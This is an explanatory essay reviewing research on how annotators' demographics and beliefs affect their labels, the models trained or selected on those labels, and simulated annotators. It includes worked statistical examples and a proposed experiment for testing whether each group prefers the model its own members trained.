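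Groups also differed on a task with right answers. When 459 people read passages and highlighted the answers to questions, Black annotators scored 0.09 lower than Asian annotators on a scale from 0 to 1, and people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had stopped at high school. Pei and Jurgens connect the racial gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity. Since these gaps are not differences in values, a gap in labels on another task is not necessarily one either.

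### Beliefs beside identity

A person's race or sex is at best an indirect sign of what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs as well as demographics. They had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people, and then fill in questionnaires about free speech, empathy, racial resentment and other topics.

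Black participants found the anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than White participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). Women's ratings were 0.32 standard deviations above men's. But Black and White participants did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

Beliefs were much better predictors. Scores on the scale for racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings, and the belief that hate speech does harm had one of 0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a trait accounts for, which comes to 26% for racist beliefs, 20% for beliefs about hate speech and 14% for political leaning. By the same measure gender accounts for about 2.5% and race for about 1%. (These shares overlap, so they can't be added up. The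 share for race would be about 2% if the sample had contained as many Black participants as White ones.)

The comparison slightly favors attitudes over demographics. The scale for racist beliefs includes denying that racial inequality exists, and people who deny it will naturally be less likely to see prejudice in a post. The figures also describe each person's average over five posts, which removes much of the randomness in single ratings. Still, the pattern held in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. For the anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues report significant or nearly significant associations with three of the attitude scales and none with race or gender.

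Beliefs also affected ratings in different directions depending on the kind of text. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. A single adjustment for how strict or lenient an annotator is would therefore not correct for both effects.

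### Where gaps appear

In some tasks the groups barely differ. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot, such as whether a manager who is afraid of layoffs should admit it to an anxious team. Each dilemma had two options, one of which showed more of a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Ten people from a pool of 550, most of them living in the United States or Britain, judged each dilemma, producing about 23,000 annotations.

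Men and women chose the option showing the trait at rates within 2 percentage points of each other on all four traits. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic option 47% of the time and people aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41% of the time. The researchers give no figures for race. The averages could hide gaps that cancel out. If young people chose the empathetic option 20 points more often than everyone else in half the dilemmas and 20 points less often in the other half, their overall rate would match everyone else's.

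Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Demographics* that Biester and colleagues (2022) also found no relevant association when they analysed annotator gender across several language tasks. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues conclude from earlier work that gaps between groups seem largest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments.

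| What people judged | Largest gap by race or ethnicity | Largest gap by age | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of anti-Black posts (Sap and colleagues) | 0.26 points out of 5 (Black and White only) | Not reported here | 0.32 standard deviations |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (Pei and Jurgens) | 0.59 points out of 5 | 0.49 points | 0.02 points, not significant |
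| Politeness of emails (Pei and Jurgens) | 0.19 points out of 5 | About 0.3 points | 0.04 points |
| Safety of chatbot replies (Homan and colleagues) | Unclear for race alone | Strong, but direction disputed within the paper | Unclear alone, varies with race |
| Everyday advice (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | No figures | 6 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

Annotators' labels differ more reliably by race and age than by gender, at least among Americans. Gender matters more when the text is an attack on a group than when it is an ordinary comment or email. Most of these studies asked people what they personally thought, so a developer who gives annotators detailed rules would probably see smaller gaps.

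### Guessing one person's labels

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for its members. Even if Black annotators rate a Reddit comment higher on average than White annotators do, a particular Black annotator may not rate it higher than a particular White one. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger, Cimiano and Hovy added layers for particular demographic groups to a model that predicts individual annotators' labels. These layers did not improve its predictions when the model was already given each annotator's identity.

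That experiment treated each trait separately, so it left open whether a fuller profile would help. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2025 on five tasks, with about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people. Three of the tasks used the DICES safety ratings and the POPQUORN offensiveness and politeness ratings described above. The other two involved rating how intimate a tweet is and how positive or negative its sentiment is.

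The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the label a particular person would give a text. One version was given only the text. The others were also given the person's age, gender, race and education, an identifying number for the person, or both. When the model predicted how annotators who were in the training data would label new texts, the demographic profile improved its predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the number made no real difference.

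The researchers then tested the models on annotators who had not appeared in training. An annotator's number could not help here, because it was not in the training data. A demographic profile should still have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate, but it gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

To find out why profiles had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues separated people whose combination of traits was unique in the data from people who shared a common combination. The gains came mainly from the unique profiles and were small and inconsistent for the common ones. If a pool contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it.

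A pattern may exist even if a model fails to learn it. The researchers scored the models by whether they picked the exact rating, and a shift of 0.29 points rarely changes which of five ratings is most likely, so the test would miss some differences that show up clearly in averages. It also covered only annotators in the United States and four traits, which did not include politics or religion.

Some other researchers report that demographics help predict annotators' labels. In an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues (2023), which Orlikowski and colleagues discuss, demographic information improved predictions, while annotators' identities made them worse than predictions from the text alone. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that contains several smaller networks and uses two or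 three of them for each prediction, chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. On ratings of toxic comments from 17,172 people, the model had smaller errors than every system it was compared with, in every demographic group. On the DICES safety ratings, where demographics predicted little, it did worse than a version of Llama.

However, Xu and colleagues' model also receives the annotator's identity, and between 40% and 92% of the annotators, depending on the dataset, appeared in both the training and the test data. Much of its success could therefore come from recognising individuals, as in the experiment with unique profiles. The result on the toxicity dataset is the best evidence that group patterns contributed something, because the overlap there was lowest, at 40%. But a fair test of how well demographics predict a new annotator's labels would use only annotators who were absent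 from the training data.

Information about a rater's values seems to predict her judgments better than demographic labels do. Sorensen and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of each rater's values. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) summarises this work and that of Orlikowski and colleagues as showing that a person's values and past annotations both predict her judgments better than demographic labels do. In a study of sexist and misogynistic text by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which Orlikowski and colleagues also cite, attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics.

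### Simulated annotators

If demographics determined labels, a developer could skip recruiting annotators and tell a language model to answer as a Black woman or a man of 65. Occhipinti and colleagues tested how well this works with 23 open-weight models, comparing their answers with 43,402 human ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from the data Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled.

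One study compared whole distributions of ratings, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. In one of its examples, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of an angry comment about laws that restrict what women do with their bodies. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two chose the middle one. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one found it very offensive, which gives the same average as the men's ratings. When Llama 70B answered as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top two ratings, so it almost entirely missed the view of the woman who found the comment very offensive.

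The match score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Without a profile, the models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college graduates better than people with less education. Adding a profile to models trained to follow instructions made little difference on average, but it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. On offensiveness, telling such a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with real Black annotators by 0.074. Telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered the match by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

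The models' offensiveness ratings exaggerated the differences between groups. Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype of the group and caution against using profiles in place of real annotators.

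These models had at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Within this range, larger models gave ratings closer to those of people in general but were no better at adopting a profile. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions improved for every group when given a profile, which suggests that instruction training causes part of the problem.

Simulated annotators also disagree too little. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models for advice on their dilemmas, sampling each model 20 times. On dilemmas where people split evenly between the two options, a model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. Pooling ten models from different families still produced at least 83% agreement. A developer who replaced a panel of women with a model simulating women would lose the disagreements among the women, which can be larger than the average difference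 between women and men.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen for that text. Across four models and four datasets on harmful content, the larger models were more confident in these labels than the smaller ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to detect when its label matches no human annotator's.

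### How a real gap can be almost useless for prediction

The surveys and the prediction tests are compatible, because averaging over many people can reveal a difference between groups that is tiny compared with the variation among individuals. Suppose two groups of equal size rate the same output. The ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and the two group averages differ by 0.2.

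A large survey will easily detect this gap. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. The gap is more than four times that, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than 1 in 100,000 surveys. A researcher could correctly report the difference as highly significant.

Knowing someone's group nevertheless says very little about her rating. One group's average lies 0.1 above the overall average and the other's lies 0.1 below it, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within groups is 1. Group membership therefore explains

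0.01 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

of the total variance. To compare individuals, take one person at random from each group. The difference between their ratings averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. If ratings follow a bell curve, the person from the higher group gives the higher rating with probability

Φ(0.2 / 1.41) ≈ 56%,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Guessing by coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

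The gaps that Sap and colleagues found for race and gender are slightly larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and raise the probability to 58%. POPQUORN's gap of 0.29 points between Black and White annotators is probably about as large, since ratings on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of about one point. With gaps this small, it is unsurprising that Pei and Jurgens found significant differences while Orlikowski and colleagues' model could learn almost nothing about new annotators from the same ratings.

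### Quotas, matching and questionnaires

Whether a quota captures a group's views depends on the size of the pool as well as its make-up. In a pool of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, with 20 people from each of the two groups in the example, the standard error of the difference is √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32, which is larger than the gap itself. In about 26% of such pools, the group that gives higher ratings in the population would give lower ratings in the pool, even though the developer had met the quota. With 200 people from each group, this would happen in about 2% of pools.

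A small average gap can also come from a few items on which groups differ a lot. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations over all items could consist of a gap of 1 on a fifth of them and none on the rest. On that fifth, a random member of the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group 76% of the time. The conversation about the lynching tree looks like an item of this kind. Demographic matching is most useful for such items, but to find them the developer first needs a diverse pool large enough to show where the groups differ.

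Developers could instead give candidates a questionnaire about their values and recruit according to the answers. Suppose questionnaire scores correlate with ratings at 0.5, close to what Sap and colleagues found for racist beliefs and for beliefs about hate speech. The scores would then explain 25% of the variance in ratings. People in the top half of scores would rate 0.8 standard deviations higher on average than people in the bottom half, four times the gap in the example. A random person from the top half would give a higher rating than a random person from the bottom half about 73% of the time.

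That advantage depends on asking the right questions. Beliefs about hate speech predict ratings of prejudiced posts, but there is no reason to expect them to predict ratings of medical advice or jokes about old age, so a developer would need different questionnaires for different tasks. Candidates can also guess which answers will get them hired, whereas their age is harder to misstate. To define a representative pool, the developer would also need to know how the values are distributed in the population and in each group within it. Census figures give the distribution of age and sex, but somebody would have to run a survey to get it for most of the attitudes that predict labels.

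A questionnaire about values would also fail to measure what people know. Two annotators may care equally about racism, but only one may recognise a phrase as a threat. Mansbridge's argument for shared experience concerns this kind of knowledge, which a person's background may predict better than her stated beliefs do.

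## Experiments that train or select models on different groups' judgments

A gap between two groups' labels matters to users only if it changes a model. Researchers can test whether it does by training a separate model on each group's judgments, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. Ali and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind, using ratings from the 1,095 Americans and Germans they had recruited.

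### Women's ratings against men's

Each participant read five chatbot replies and rated each for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The researchers generated the replies with a model that had no safety filtering, and sometimes told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. The replies therefore probably differed more in the values they expressed than a commercial chatbot's replies would.

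Men found the replies less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware (better at recognising and considering the user's feelings) than liberals did, and Black participants found them more so than White participants did. The paper reports these gaps as 18%, 27% and 44% respectively, but these are differences in odds, and the differences in the share of participants who agreed are smaller. If 30% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 26% of men agreed. If half of White participants called a reply emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 59% of Black participants did.

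The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. For toxicity, they compared women with men. For emotional awareness, they compared liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. They repeated the training on seven openly available models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, all with weakened or no safety training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 and classified each reply as emotionally aware or not.

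Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives', meaning that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more replies in every hundred as emotionally aware. White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

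The choice of raters mattered more for emotional awareness than for toxicity, relative to the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by about 0.24, and the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's was about a seventh of that. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised awareness by only 0.083, and the political and racial differences were more than half of that.

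Group differences on one quality did not clearly carry over to the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings and models trained on men's had similar emotional awareness, and models trained on each group's emotional awareness ratings had similar toxicity. This is a little surprising, because the overall effect of training did carry over. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, nearly as much as models trained on awareness ratings. The groups may have differed on just one quality, or the effect on the other may have been too small to detect.

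### How lenient raters can lower a model's score

In all three comparisons, the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings did worse when GPT-4o-mini scored it. Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Men saw less toxicity, but the models trained on their ratings were scored as more toxic.

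Leniency alone does not necessarily cause this. DPO learns from which of two replies got the higher rating, and adding one point to every rating doesn't change which is higher. But on a five-point scale, leniency can create ties at the top. Suppose three replies deserve 3, 4 and 5 by GPT-4o-mini's standard, and strict raters give them exactly those ratings. Lenient raters would add a point to each, but the scale stops at 5, so they give 4, 5 and 5. The model can't learn from these ratings that the third reply is better than the second.

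Leniency can also matter if a developer accepts every reply rated 4 or above as a good example. The strict raters then accept replies that average 4.5 by GPT-4o-mini's standard. The lenient raters accept all three, which average 4, so a model trained on their ratings learns from worse examples. The scale's ceiling is the likelier of these two explanations for Ali and colleagues' results, because they describe the accepted reply as the one with the higher rating.

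Another possible explanation is that Black participants recognised emotional awareness in replies where GPT-4o-mini would not. A model trained on their ratings would then produce more such replies, and GPT-4o-mini would give it a lower score for doing what those participants wanted. In that case, the model serves Black users better than its score suggests. If the leniency explanation is right, it serves them worse than the model trained on White participants' ratings.

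Asking Black participants to compare the two models would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not ask any group to judge the model trained on its ratings. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and two human experts who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with them 85% of the time. Changing the raters changed the model, so the experiment is evidence of responsiveness, but it doesn't test congruence, which would require knowing which model each group prefers.

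The check by experts also can't rule out bias in the scoring. Random mistakes by GPT-4o-mini would affect both models about equally and make the real difference between them look smaller. But if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness much as White liberals would, its mistakes would favour the models trained on White liberals' ratings and could produce a difference of five replies in a hundred.

### Seven models, but one set of raters

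The results held across seven models, but the paper describes only one set of ratings for each group, and all seven models learned from those same two sets. The repetition shows that these sets produce different models, but not that new ratings from the same groups would differ in the same way.

This matters most for the racial comparison. The study's 138 Black participants each rated five replies, so they supplied about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching set from White participants could contain no more than that. Each set therefore covered at most 39% of the 1,761 replies. Participants got their replies at random, so most of the replies in one set were probably missing from the other. Some of the difference between the models could come from which replies happened to be in each set.

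The groups also differ in more than the trait that defines them. Germans made up nearly half the sample, and Black participants may well have been mostly American. If so, comparing White and Black participants also partly compares countries. Ali and colleagues adjusted for country, politics and age when they analysed the ratings, but they do not report doing so when they chose ratings for training.

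Members of a group often disagreed, too. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from many women who disagree with one another, as the small average gaps in earlier surveys would suggest.

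The researchers could check how much of the effect is due to group membership without recruiting anyone new. They would shuffle the group labels, so that each "group" was a random mixture of people, and train a new pair of models on the shuffled sets. Repeating this a few dozen times would show how much two models usually differ when the groups are random. If random sets of 690 ratings often produced a difference of 0.046, the racial result would be unremarkable.

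### Combining the ratings mattered more than who gave them

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the toxicity ratings. Most of these choices changed toxicity more than replacing all the male raters with women did.

| Change in training | Further reduction in toxicity (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point ratings | 0.044 |
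| Averaging each reply's ratings instead of taking a majority vote | 0.071 |
| Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, when training on both qualities at once | 0.139 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and the method rewards those that score above the average for that prompt.

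The first row compares an all-female pool with an all-male one, a bigger difference than any realistic quota would make. InstructGPT's annotators were about 44% women. If the effect is roughly proportional to women's share, raising that share to 50% would lower toxicity by 0.06 × 0.035, or about 0.002. A developer could make the other changes in the table in full with the raters it already has.

Keeping every rating also gave the model more data, which could explain some of its advantage. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but a majority vote leaves only one label for each of the 1,761 replies. The effect of dataset size is clearest for another method, which kept only the replies on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so about 250 remained, and toxicity fell by only 0.039 compared with the untrained models.

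Averaging cut toxicity by 0.229, but majority voting cut it by only 0.158. The amount of data can't explain this gap, because both methods leave one label per reply. A likelier reason is that the average reply had only about three raters. When two raters disagree, or three give three different ratings, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority voting must often have amounted to picking one person's rating at random. A method that deliberately used one rater's label for each reply cut toxicity by 0.146, almost the same as majority voting.

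Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results support avoiding majority votes when there are few raters. They are weaker evidence for the claim about minorities, because averaging also hides who disagreed with whom, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Both methods may have done better than majority voting mainly because they use all the information in a small number of noisy ratings.

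### Classifiers built from separate pools

Companies that moderate online discussion use classifiers, programs that label comments as acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier's output is easier to compare with what people in a group think than a chatbot's is, because it is a single label rather than a whole reply.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Two thirds of the comments came from samples that mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people, so the groups had good reason to differ. The researchers also trained a classifier on each pool's labels.

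The pools were very similar on average. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The LGBTQ pool was stricter than the control pool for all five labels (toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats). The African American pool was more likely than the control pool to label a comment an identity attack, but less likely to label it an insult. A classifier trained on the African American pool's labels could therefore become stricter about identity attacks and more lenient about insults.

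Groups whose ratings differ little on average can still disagree strongly about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. The same was true of the LGBTQ and control pools. Of these comments, 71% mentioned identity groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that such comments need raters from the relevant group.

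But an average of five ratings is unreliable, so two pools with identical views can differ by a point by chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63. Chance would then produce a gap of at least one point on about 11% of comments. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it would do so on about 5%. Comments about identity may be the ones on which individuals disagree most, whatever their group. Comparing two control pools with each other would have shown how much of the 12% to expect by chance.

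The recruitment may also have reduced the differences. Candidates answered 50 test questions, saw an explanation when they got one wrong, and had to score at least 75%. The recruiting company then chose the most accurate candidates. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the groups out of the test, but all the raters had still learned the same idea of toxicity before starting. They were also all between 18 and 35.

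### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose whose judgments count after the data has been collected. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of an imaginary 12-person jury, for example by reserving three seats for Black women and two for conservative men. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

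Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit or Twitch to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The proportion of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as among the dataset's original annotators, about three quarters of whom were White. The juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic, when the classifier was trained on the same dataset. Most of the moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation.

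That 13.6% can't be attributed to diversity alone, because the juries and the ordinary classifier used different prediction methods. The juries' method was more accurate even when the jury had the same make-up as the actual annotators. Its predictions of the average rating of ten real annotators were off by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Some decisions would therefore have changed even if every moderator had asked for a jury that matched the original pool. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the pool, using the new method for both, would isolate the effect of diversity.

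Two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose label changed, and 37% of the time about the rest. This makes sense, since changing the jury can't alter a verdict everyone agrees on. It also suggests that counting reversed decisions measures a quota's effect better than comparing average toxicity, which may barely move if some comments become acceptable and others become unacceptable.

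Gordon and colleagues also tested how much the system learns from group membership. An ordinary classifier's predictions of an individual annotator's ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotator's group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding her identity reduced it further to 0.61. Group memberships accounted for less than a third of the total improvement, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that knowing the individual helps much more than knowing her demographics.

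Modelling individual annotators reduced prediction error more for some groups than for others. The ordinary classifier was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for White annotators. The jury system was off by 0.65 and 0.60, which narrowed the gap from 0.25 points to 0.05. These errors come closer to measuring congruence than an outside judge's scores do, because they are based on comparing predictions with what members of the group said. But they measure only the system's predictions for each person. The comment still gets one verdict, which can be far from Black annotators' judgments even if the system predicts those judgments perfectly.

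Choosing the jury openly lets people argue about its make-up, which Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions, and that anyone who picks a jury of racists will get a racist classifier.

### Choosing between finished models

Developers also use people's judgments to decide which of several models to release. Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (2024) assembled PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to replies from 21 models in 8,011 live conversations. The dataset links the ratings to each person's background, so researchers can test whether giving one group's ratings more weight changes which model ranks first.

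Choosing between models by majority vote can be very sensitive to the make-up of the annotator pool. Suppose 60% of older people prefer model X to model Y, while 48% of everyone else does. If older people are a tenth of the pool, X gets 49.2% of the votes and loses. If they are a fifth, it gets 50.4% and wins. That shift of 1.2 percentage points changes which model all users get.

A result this sensitive is also unreliable. With one vote from each of 1,500 people, the standard error of X's share is about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than either margin of victory. Another sample with the same share of older people could easily have picked the other model. PRISM's sample also isn't proportional to the world's population. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of PRISM's participants were White and over 40% came from the United States or Britain.

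### Training a model for each country

Agarwal and colleagues came close to testing congruence when they trained a separate model for each of five countries and asked people from three of those countries to judge the results.

The researchers took their training data from the Integrated Values Survey instead of from annotators. The survey covers representative samples in 92 countries and includes questions such as whether children should be obedient. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic dilemmas with two possible replies, one that fitted the answers and one that went against them. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs. The researchers used DPO to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on roughly 18,000 pairs from each of India, Brazil,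 Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

The test used a different survey, GLOBE, which surveyed middle managers to measure nine cultural traits, such as how much competition or inequality of power a society favours. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and another model scored the answers on the same traits. Training brought the scores closer to the target country's in all five cases, reducing the error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by 6% at most.

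The researchers then showed evaluators pairs of replies, one from the trained model and one from the original, without saying which was which, and asked which was more typical of the country's values. The probability that an evaluator picked the trained model's reply was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The result in Brazil was not significantly better than chance.

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user would notice a difference, because the evaluators saw only the 36 dilemmas on which the models' automated scores were furthest apart. More importantly, the evaluators answered for their country and not for themselves. The researchers asked them to do this because they were not a representative sample. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. The researchers also asked which reply fitted the evaluator's own values, but did not report the answers.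 A reply can seem typical of India because it matches what most Indians want, or because it matches a stereotype of them.

The evaluators also never compared one country's model with another's, so it is unclear whether Indians preferred the Indian model because it was Indian. Agarwal and colleagues found that their five models differed much less than the countries do, with only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Indian evaluators might therefore have found the Japanese model just as typical. Training models to copy the preferred replies directly kept 30% of the variation, so some of the loss seems to come from DPO rather than the data.

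On one trait, gender equality, the models came no closer on average to their countries' scores. The researchers suspect that this trait conflicts with the original model's safety training, since matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. If that is right, a developer's earlier decisions can limit how far a group's preferences change a model.

### Do ordinary preference data carry values?

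Survey answers about obedience or work reveal values much more directly than a choice between two chatbot replies. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also trained models on real annotators' preferences from the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Training on the Indian annotators' choices brought the model moderately closer to India's GLOBE profile, but training on the Brazilian annotators' choices did not bring it closer to Brazil's. Yet these training sets, with about 54,000 pairs for India and 33,000 for Brazil, were larger than the survey-based ones.

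In direct comparisons, Indian evaluators had a 62% chance of choosing the survey-based model over the one trained on Indian annotators' choices. Brazilian evaluators had a roughly even chance (52%). The researchers suggest that datasets of this kind mostly record which generic reply people like better. Even if all the annotators are Brazilian, their choices between two similar holiday itineraries are weak evidence of Brazilian values.

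The replies annotators choose between also matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. When the candidate replies are all alike, people with different values can't express those differences by choosing among them. The researchers found that prompting a model to make its candidate replies deliberately different greatly improved how well models could learn varied preferences from training. The instructions for the survey-based pairs went further, asking for two strong arguments on opposite sides.

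An informal experiment with PRISM used only conversations without political or moral content. It trained four copies of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 choices by raters from one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). The trained copies differed slightly in style. For example, the American one used more colons and the British one more question marks. But no copy was reliably closer than the others to its own country's answers in opinion surveys. This null result is weak evidence on its own, because so little data might not change any model's opinions. It is consistent with the Brazilian null result, though, and both suggest that a national quota will do little to represent a country's values if annotators only rate everyday requests.

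### An experiment that would test congruence

To test this properly, researchers would have to ask members of each group which model they want. They could start with two groups, such as people over 65 and people under 40, and randomly divide each into annotators and judges. The roles need to be separate because a model might learn its annotators' personal habits and please them without pleasing anyone else their age.

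All the annotators would rate the same replies. The replies to each prompt would differ substantially and include the kind that each group is likely to want. The researchers would train one model on the older annotators' choices and another on the younger annotators'. They would then show judges from both age groups the two models' replies to new prompts, without saying which model wrote which, and ask, "Which reply would you rather get?"

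The experiment would need to ask younger judges as well as older ones. If 60% of the older judges preferred the model trained by older people, that model might simply be better, perhaps because older annotators worked more carefully. The younger judges' answers would show whether the preference was specific to older people.

| Older judges who prefer the older annotators' model | Younger judges who prefer it | Interpretation |
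|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Each group prefers the model its own members trained |
| 60% | 60% | The older annotators' model is better for both groups |
| 40% | 40% | The younger annotators' model is better for both groups |
| 50% | 50% | Neither group has a preference overall |

The same test would resolve the puzzle in Ali and colleagues' results. If Black and White judges each preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings, the groups would seem to have different standards of emotional awareness. If both preferred the model trained on White participants' ratings, leniency would be the better explanation, and training on Black participants' ratings would have given Black users a model they liked less.

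The experiment would not need many judges. If 55% of older judges and 45% of younger ones preferred the older annotators' model, the researchers would need about 390 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each judge compared ten pairs of replies, and the correlation between answers from the same judge was 0.1, about 75 judges per group would be enough. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many, or 300 per group. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total, so the cost of recruiting judges should not be a serious obstacle.

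The researchers would also have to repeat the training with different samples of annotators from each group, and with random mixtures of both. Otherwise their results would have the same problem as those from the seven models, which were all trained on one set of ratings. They should choose the test prompts at random, too. If they instead tested the prompts on which the models differ most, they would need to report how often such prompts come up in ordinary use.

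To find out what a quota does, the researchers would need to go beyond comparing the two extreme models and train others on mixed pools, one with 10% older people and one with 30%. Older judges would then compare the models trained on those pools. The researchers would do this once with averaged ratings and once with a majority vote, since the rule for combining judgments could determine whether the extra older annotators have any effect. The quota has worked if older judges prefer the model trained on the pool with more older people.

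## Matching red teamers and raters to the group at risk

People who recommend demographic matching make two separate claims. They say that red teamers from a group will find more of the failures that would hurt that group, and that raters from the group will recognise more of those failures.

Both claims are based on the idea that lived experience is a form of expertise. Developers ask doctors to judge medical answers, and Weidinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who have been stereotyped. A rater who has often heard an insult may recognise it when a model only hints at it. A red teamer who knows what people say about her group may test a chatbot much as a malicious user would. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that matching is more legitimate, since the people an output insults arguably have the best claim to decide whether it is offensive. That argument would hold even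 if matched and unmatched raters gave identical labels, but in that case matching would not change the labels or any model trained on them.

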